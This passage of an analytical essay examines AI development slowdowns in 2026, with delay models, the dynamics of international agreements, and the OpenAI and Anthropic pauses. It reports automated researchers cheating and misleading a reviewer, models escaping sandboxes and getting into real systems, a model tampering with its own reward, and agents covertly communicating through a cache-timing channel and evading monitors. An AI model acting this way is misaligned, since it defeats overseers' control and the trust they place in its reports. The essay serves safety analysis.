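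The contest favored the AI system. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the scores and passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at frontier developers might have done better with more time and resources. They did show that current AI systems can search through many plausible fixes very cheaply when they can use a benchmark to check which ones work.

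In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability, so a developer may not need to wait for a stronger model before automating work on its newest one. But the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so a good score is weak evidence of alignment in general.

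These results give Belrose's side some support. The automated researchers ran on a 2026 frontier model, so a lasting halt at GPT-4 would have prevented the experiment. If each new generation of models does this work noticeably better, every month of slowdown also delays some faster safety research.

However, a slowdown that leaves Opus 4.8 in use would not take away the automated researchers that already exist, and they made good use of old ideas. Nearly all their methods against sycophancy built on a technique from 2023, and 95 percent of those against power seeking used preference training, mostly in a form published the same year. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from the sycophancy task, the automated researchers closed 20.7 percent of the gap, down from 29.4 percent, although each version was run only once. Research from 2023, the year of the first pause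 debate, was therefore still useful on newer models three years later.

The larger doubt is whether the results extend beyond problems with a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so automated researchers might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. Developers would then go ahead with a new model in the false belief that they had aligned it, which is worse than knowing they had failed to find a solution.

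Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem. Even so, they caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. They reported no methods from these attempts as results, but they warn that an AI that pursued its score more strongly could tamper with the evaluation. Where humans must check the work themselves, getting automated researchers later delays safety research less than it seems to, because human checking would have limited progress anyway.

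### Which research needs a new model

Theoretical research doesn't need a model. For example, Bowkis and colleagues' recent argument about undetected errors concerns what human and AI reviewers can check, and does not depend on any particular system. Byrnes said in 2023 that he could have done his research in 2017, and that the same was true of a well-known project on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Theoretical work could continue through any pause, but researchers disagree about its value. McGrath thought most attempts to solve the problem posed by that project had not been particularly useful and had often reinvented existing methods.

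Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, but the model need not be new. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. In a study by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers used this finding when training Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, to resist jailbreaks. A halt to frontier training would barely affect this kind of work.

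Testing frontier models requires the newest ones, as in the audit of the early Opus 4.8. A pause would cut off the supply of new models, but it would also reduce the need for testing, because much of it checks whether a particular new model is dangerous. Researchers would still lose general lessons, such as how a failure changes as models grow. Researchers outside the companies also need access to the models, a separate constraint that rules can ease or tighten.

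Safeguards vary more in how much their development depends on capable models. Training a model to refuse disguised harmful requests works on a model as small as Phi-4-mini. A monitor for misconduct by other AI systems is harder to test, because the test needs a model that could plausibly fool it. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to review the work of the automated researchers, but those researchers were not trying hard to escape detection. Testers can instead have an existing model act misaligned, which partly makes up for the lack of a more capable one. Protecting a model from theft depends on computers, buildings and staff, and hardly at all on having a more capable model.

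### Work that takes years however many people do it

Karnofsky thought developers might need years to build adequate information security. He also thought nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come, and that even decades might not be enough. Extra staff speed up only the tasks that people can do in parallel. If a project has six months of work that a team can divide and 18 months of steps that each depend on the one before, ten times as many people would cut the total from 24 months to 18.6.

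Much safety work has to be done in sequence. Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can build a test for it, and researchers need the test before they can compare fixes. They then have to train the repaired model further to see whether the repair lasts, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Security teams similarly have to build a defence before they can attack it and learn what to rebuild.

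AI systems can shorten the thinking between steps, but not always the steps themselves. The automated researchers made about 150 attempts per failure, five at a time, which is roughly 30 rounds. With half an hour of training per round, that takes 15 hours. If each attempt took a week, the search would take about seven months, and only 12 rounds would fit in a 90-day waiting period. Running all 150 at once would save time, but the researchers could not use earlier results to design later attempts. When Chen and colleagues stopped the automated researchers from reading each other's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, again in a single run.

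AI agents could realistically spend a week on a single attempt at a task. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so they think researchers will need many long runs to observe these failures reliably. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automating both kinds of research would widen the gap, and slowing capability research would become more valuable. Carlsmith argues more generally that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have.

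### How to measure the dependence

An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Four groups of equally experienced safety researchers would get the same computing power and the same list of problems. The first group would use only models at least a year old, both as objects of study and as research assistants. The second would use the newest models for both. The third would study new models with old assistants, and the fourth would study old models with new assistants. Comparing the groups would separate the value of studying a better model from the value of having a better assistant.

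Each month, independent evaluators would apply every group's methods to a model more capable than any the groups had used, and measure how much the methods reduced its failures on hidden tests. Dividing the first group's results by the second's would estimate what fraction of its usual pace safety research keeps when researchers have to work with older models. Applying Gan's pause condition requires this number. If Belrose is right, the monthly results of the groups studying old models should shrink as they run out of things to learn, while Colbourn's estimate implies steady results for years.

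Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' software to run a cheaper version of the experiment without human participants. They would replace Opus 4.8 with a series of older models, keep the ten failures and the 48 hours, and see how quickly the results get worse as the models get older. The Sonnet 5 test doesn't show this because it used a different target model and different rules.

Both versions would miss failures that nobody has yet thought to test for, and those may matter most. A retrospective test would help, in which researchers apply the safety methods they had developed by the end of 2024 to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face and count how many still work.

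## How much delay a slowdown produces, and for whom

Safety researchers gain time from a slowdown only if it delays dangerous capabilities. A month of holding back usually delays them by less than a month, because some causes of progress continue in the meantime. If only some developers hold back, their rivals may develop these capabilities first.

### Catch-up

In his account of the 2023 debate for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that AI progresses because researchers find better ways to build models and manufacturers make faster, cheaper chips. A pause in training large models slows the researchers slightly, since they have fewer large models to test ideas on, but it doesn't slow improvements in chips. When the pause ends, all the companies rush to use the better chips, and progress that would have taken six months comes in one jump. Alexander thought gradual progress was safer, because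 developers can find and fix faults in fairly simple models before they build much stronger ones.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid catch-up only if they end suddenly or developers evade them, and only if progress can then largely return to where it would have been without them. In that case, a temporary slowdown can delay powerful AI but shorten the period developers spend close to it, when many people expect safety research to be most useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly warns that a pause that ends before this period may not lengthen it and could shorten it.

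The takeoff model from Gan's work on risk ceilings, which Gan (2026) uses again in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. If a developer spends a constant x percent of its compute on capability research, the number of months T that it needs to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts follows from:

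2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 50 percent, T is 18 months. Halving the share to 25 percent raises T to 22.1 months rather than doubling it, because the developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

A pause likewise produces less delay than its length. Suppose the developer stops capability research for the first 12 months and then returns to its 50 percent share. Under the same equations, it arrives at about month 23, only about five months later than it would have without the pause. It also crosses the upper half of the capability range, where Gan places three quarters of the danger, in about two months instead of nearly three.

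The developer could avoid this by following the schedule that Gan proposes for meeting a risk ceiling. It would start with an eighth of its compute and follow its original path a year late, and it could spend the rest of its compute on safety research. The delay would then be a full year, and the dangerous stretch would last as long as before. Catch-up therefore depends heavily on how a slowdown ends. A regulator could lift a compute cap gradually and adjust the rate as it learns more, but a company with rivals is unlikely to hold back seven eighths of its chips voluntarily.

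Both chips and ideas accumulate during a pause. The AI Futures Project has suggested enforcing a pause simply by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. It concedes that companies might generate training data for later use, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. For a long international pause, it worries more about the chips, because unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder", could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

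### How much delay each measure would produce

The most specific estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran Amodei's proposals through the group's forecasting model. He estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period that a developer kept to throughout the takeoff would delay these milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively.

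These delays are large compared with the length of the wait because the wait recurs with each new AI system. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Each wait makes the developer do that research with an older system, and this slows the work more as the improvement from one system to the next grows. The second milestone is therefore delayed more than the first.

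Postponing a single training run has a much smaller effect. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. Research continued in the meantime. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or half a day or less per week of postponement. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

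All of these numbers are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the waiting-period results as highly uncertain. He also generously assumed that the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply from January 2027 and to every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. The results also depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. If it contributes less than assumed, a waiting period delays developers less, although there is also less of a takeoff to slow down.

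Limits on compute could produce longer delays. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors verify how companies use their chips, and that companies use no more than 15 percent of them for capability research. They estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by roughly a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

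Models of compute limits give very different estimates of the delay. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and training would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In Gan's equation, a tenfold cut lengthens 18 months to only about 33. Even with no growth in compute, his assumptions would make research only about 3.2 times slower.

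*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would double every eight. But the paper's model assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need compute, so it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, the case in which a limit on chips would help least.

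Evasion would shorten any of these delays. For example, a company that had to use most of its compute to serve customers could pay one of those customers to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning such purchases, along with training on customer data, and having auditors inside the company check compliance.

### When only the careful developers slow down

Alexander's second objection to a simple pause was that, if enforcement were weak, the most safety-conscious companies would obey it and lose their lead to the others. Belrose similarly predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to employers in countries without a pause. Fist and colleagues propose five tests for any policy, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

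Anthropic's own statements suggest that restraint sets it back against competitors. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check when a training run was originally due to start. That would include rivals who might match a delay.

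In a paper on shared hazard, Gan estimates how competition affects the pace of AI development. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their compute goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain, while arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company that speeds up therefore gets the whole competitive advantage but bears only a third of the added hazard.

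In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent.

However, the common rule would nearly halt capability research. According to the equation above, taking 69 months means spending about 0.06 percent of compute on it. The companies in the model accept this because their payoff leaves out revenue from customers and the benefits of better AI to everyone else. The 4.1 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a politically realistic rule would achieve.

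In Gan's model, most of the pressure to race comes from competition for the prize. Removing that competition first, while each company still bears only its share of the hazard, eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The result depends on which of these two factors is removed first, and averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the difference. That average falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75. Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on capability research, so the model doesn't independently predict that they race. When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition reproduces that choice.

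If one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. All three companies are equally dangerous in this model, but if the one that slows down were the most careful, as Alexander feared, the result would be worse, because more of the frontier work would move to companies with weaker safeguards.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but in the model they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

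In Gan's model, publishing capability research immediately would slow the race because no company could get ahead by doing more research. He admits that real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### A rival in another country

A government can bind every company in its territory and still face the same problem abroad. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and progresses by doing its own research and learning from the leader. This learning, which Gan calls diffusion, closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the rival's progress.

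If the leader halts, the rival has less and less to learn from it. With a gap G, diffusion closing a fraction d of it each month, and the rival's own research proceeding at a constant speed a, the time to catch up is:

ln(1 + dG/a) / d

The more a rival depends on the leader, the longer a given lead lasts after the leader stops. In Gan's full model, where research also accelerates, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which judged that China was about 4 to 8 months behind the US and would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't save effort by following American ones, which it calls "drafting".

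In the model, the leader therefore appears able to pause for a year without falling behind. If both countries race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and the same pause by both countries lowers it to 27 percent, so an agreement adds little in the first year. If the leader paused alone for more than a year, it would be behind when it restarted, but a 24-month pause by both countries would lower the risk to 7 percent.

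These results assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI protects the world from the other country's AI. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. I can find no good reason to be confident in either assumption, and nearly all the benefit of the longer pause depends on which one is correct.

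The leader can also slow down without stopping, but to stay ahead indefinitely it has to spend at least about 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research. The common rule from Gan's other paper, which sets the best pace for three companies on their own, would put American companies far below that. The rival overtakes after about 20 months if the leader spends 0.5 percent, and after 12 if it spends nothing, so under the common rule the American lead would disappear within 12 to 20 months.

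Gan finds that two domestic measures, a monthly risk ceiling and a rule that AI research may use only older models, can lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's risk. Both put most of the delay late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is already very capable. Requiring minimum shares of compute to go to customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly. A waiting period is similar to the older-models rule, but if it lasts only 60 to 90 days, the effect may be small.

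### How long an agreement could last

If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other will secretly continue. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 when both pause, 3.2 when it advances undetected while the other waits, and 1.0 when both race. If an inspector catches the cheating in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as when both pause.

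Inspectors have to catch a cheater before it catches up with the leader, and they have less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a rival that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but only 8.61 months if it waits a year and 5.74 if it waits two. Inspectors therefore have to work harder to keep the same chance of catching it in time. Eventually inspection costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating instead of racing.

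With Gan's figures, voluntary cooperation is possible until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to matching safety research. Without that commitment, halving the cost of inspection extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project's preferred international plan includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods.

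The dates deserve little trust, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his own simulation a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while its rival cheats still finishes first. The direction of the result is more reliable, because it depends only on compute growing and inspection being costly. A long agreement would need to limit compute growth or make inspection cheaper over time.

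### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want the US to slow down before any international agreement exists, but they disagree about how much that would reduce the risks. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to imply that a domestic slowdown could achieve this, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

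He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing, and try to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely.

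Amodei still supports international coordination, the third step of his September plan. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, lists the levels of cooperation he described. They range from bans on clearly dangerous uses, through shared testing before release and a limit on the speed of self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or pause. He thought the last was unlikely soon because countries could cheat and others would struggle to verify compliance. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft.

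Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping. If Amodei is right, the US may be able to take that time on its own. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would not necessarily need an agreement to regulate. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more as AI systems do more of the research.

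The AI Futures Project accepts part of this case. It says that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, by leaving them weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. It also notes that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China the results. But it thinks a slowdown in the US alone can produce a year or so of delay at most, unless China regulates too.

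Gan's results support Lifland's view, since a year's pause by one country still leaves a 29 percent risk, which is not very small. But this support is not independent, because Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's own example. Someone who expects faster progress on alignment would get a lower risk from the same equations.

Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would separate his worry about China from his confidence that developers can build AI safely, but it would not by itself bring an agreement closer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.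 The US has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

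## What the slowdowns of 2026 did to safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their development several times in 2026, although no law or treaty required it. These slowdowns are the closest thing to a test of whether safety research continues while capability research is paused. They were short, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the two companies.

Several of the slowdowns affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it does well. Each task comes with a simulated workplace and a scoring rule, together called an RL environment. Developers run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system that is supposed to contain them. In the summer, both companies found that their models had got into real computer systems during tests.

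*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what Anthropic did in the spring and summer. The table combines these accounts with press reports on the later slowdowns.

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | Safety work meanwhile | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
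| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Staff reviewed and repaired environments | Problems in over 10% of environments |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features and some training research | Until early summer for most teams | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Tighter access and network controls |
| OpenAI, July and August | Frontier models' use of risky tools in research, and RL on models meant for release | Two weeks for RL; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Some continued, and some waited but had priority | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation |
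| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations by outside partners and, briefly, its own | Probably under six weeks | The halt stopped safety tests | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, and rules for partners |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Staff built a detector for escape attempts | Most RL running again by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days at most | Evaluation stopped, but tests of containment went on | Repairs to several escape routes |
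| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Over 100 more staff moving to safety projects | None yet |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new model for capability research | 14 days per model | Reportedly exempt | None yet |

Some of these lengths are estimates. Anthropic gives no start date for its halt to cyber evaluations, but OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted the investigation that led to the halt, and the evaluations were running again by 31 August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days by the company's count. OpenAI counts from 20 September, when it stopped a single training run. It decided to stop the rest later, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

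### Why some safety work stopped too

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can break into computer systems. Developers switch off the model's usual safeguards for the test, which would otherwise hide what it can do. Anthropic directly halted safety research when it stopped its outside partners from running these tests on unreleased models. It stopped them because the tests had become dangerous. Until then, Anthropic had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and one partner had misconfigured it.

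OpenAI's first step was also broad. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, then an unreleased model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which let safety researchers resume sooner than others but suggests that some of their work had stopped with everything else.

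Other safety research continued throughout. While its largest RL run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that its models were aligned before going ahead with the large run.

The September pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. (Inference means running a trained model.) Read literally, that includes safety evaluations. But OpenAI also made further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, a condition for resuming. It used its strongest models for this, according to the summary of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so some tests of containment must have continued. It is unclear whether researchers could also test the models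 for deception or reward hacking during the pause.

Belrose had predicted that a pause would hold back alignment research by leaving researchers without capable enough models. In these cases they had the models but could not run them safely. Formally exempting alignment research would not have helped much, because an alignment experiment that lets an agent run code needs a secure sandbox just as capability training does. Bostrom's argument for a late pause also depends on such controls, since he expects safety progress to be fastest when researchers can probe a finished system under controlled conditions. In the summer of 2026, both companies had to stop and build better controls before their researchers could do that.

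### Where the staff and computing power went

Anthropic gives the most detail about staff. In early April its security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Besides the 150 product engineers, some researchers left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. The move started months before Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents and was mostly over by then, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported it as if it were under way at the end of August.

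The transfers in November came more directly out of capability research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Each such transfer both slows capability research and speeds up safety work, whereas a pause that leaves everyone in their old team only slows capability research. Anthropic has not said what share of its technical staff these transfers involve.

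There is much less evidence for OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company shifted resources toward safety in August, but OpenAI's own account includes only a figure for computing power and no staff numbers. The company's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. When a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful AI investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

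OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers, although the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. At 20 percent, OpenAI could do about 17 percent less of the monitored work with a fixed number of chips. Unlike the pause, this overhead lasts as long as OpenAI runs the monitors.

Neither company said in its August account what it did with the chips that the paused training would have used. This is a large gap in the evidence, because in Gan's model a pause reduces risk much more if the freed compute goes to safety research.

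Most of the work the companies describe was security and monitoring. Anthropic restricted access to systems that hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), made its computing clusters block outgoing internet traffic by default, and tightened its sandboxes. By the time Amodei announced the pretraining delay, the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though this count does not measure their severity. These measures make a model harder to steal and less likely to escape, but they do not by themselves make the next model better behaved. They do make it safer to run alignment experiments on dangerous models, and the risk of running those experiments was the obstacle in the summer.

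### What the companies found

The April freeze is the clearest case of a slowdown working as its supporters hope. By the spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its staff could check them and filter out or fix the flawed ones. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, in some runs. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

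Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' creators tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left bad environments in training for longer than necessary.

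To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which a model could cheat, or already had. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less, and so did the same model before this training.

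Flawed environments can therefore make a model dangerous, so removing them probably reduced risk. The experiment doesn't show how much the freeze helped, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, while most of the environments in its normal training passed review. A better test would be to train one model on the environments as they were before the freeze and another on the repaired set.

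The security effort that began in April went less well. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. More time on the same plan would not have helped unless someone had thought to check the partners' test environments.

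Partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to do that checking themselves. Anthropic asks them to let the model try to escape from the sandbox, offline and under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, since an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for workarounds, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

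OpenAI's experience also shows that a pause can end before it has achieved its purpose. OpenAI used the August pause partly to harden its research environments. About a month later, an agent in training got past the network restrictions through a gap in their filtering, which led to the September pause.

During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which supposedly isolated agents exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses. It now trains its frontier models without access to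 the live internet and gives them stored web pages to practise on.

Some of these findings also help other organisations. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use, and its maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents that found the flaws were OpenAI's strongest, so this is also an example of capable models speeding up safety work.

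In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards, which they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

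### The waiting period and its exemption

On 30 November Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day waiting period. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

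The waiting period separates capability research from safety research more directly than any other slowdown of 2026, since safety work with the new model is reportedly exempt. The rule Amodei wants in law has a similar exemption, because its wording, as Lifland quotes it, would only forbid using the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

During the wait, safety researchers have a better research assistant than capability researchers do. Two weeks is enough for some useful work. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested had up to 48 hours to search for a fix to an alignment failure, so seven such searches could run one after another in that time. But two weeks is too short for most projects in which each step takes a week, and for seeing whether a fix survives months of further training. Lifland would prefer a longer wait, but also values the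 14-day one as practice in this kind of pacing.

The exemption depends on deciding what counts as safety work, and the April freeze shows how hard that can be. Repairing a broken RL environment removes an opportunity to cheat, which makes the trained model safer. It also gives the model a task it can learn from, which may make it more capable. If Anthropic used a new model to repair environments during the 14 days, then under a voluntary rule an Anthropic employee would decide whether the exemption covered it. A narrow reading would delay useful safety work for two weeks, and a generous one would let much of the capability research continue.

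### Whether the slowdowns were big enough to matter

Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) welcomed the summer's pauses and new controls, but some wanted more. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some of their work and that "neither is stopping". The pauses also came as development was speeding up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks a year earlier, but the company would also need only six weeks to make it up.

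Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also called the delays in launching models costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not mind, although the rise could have had other causes.

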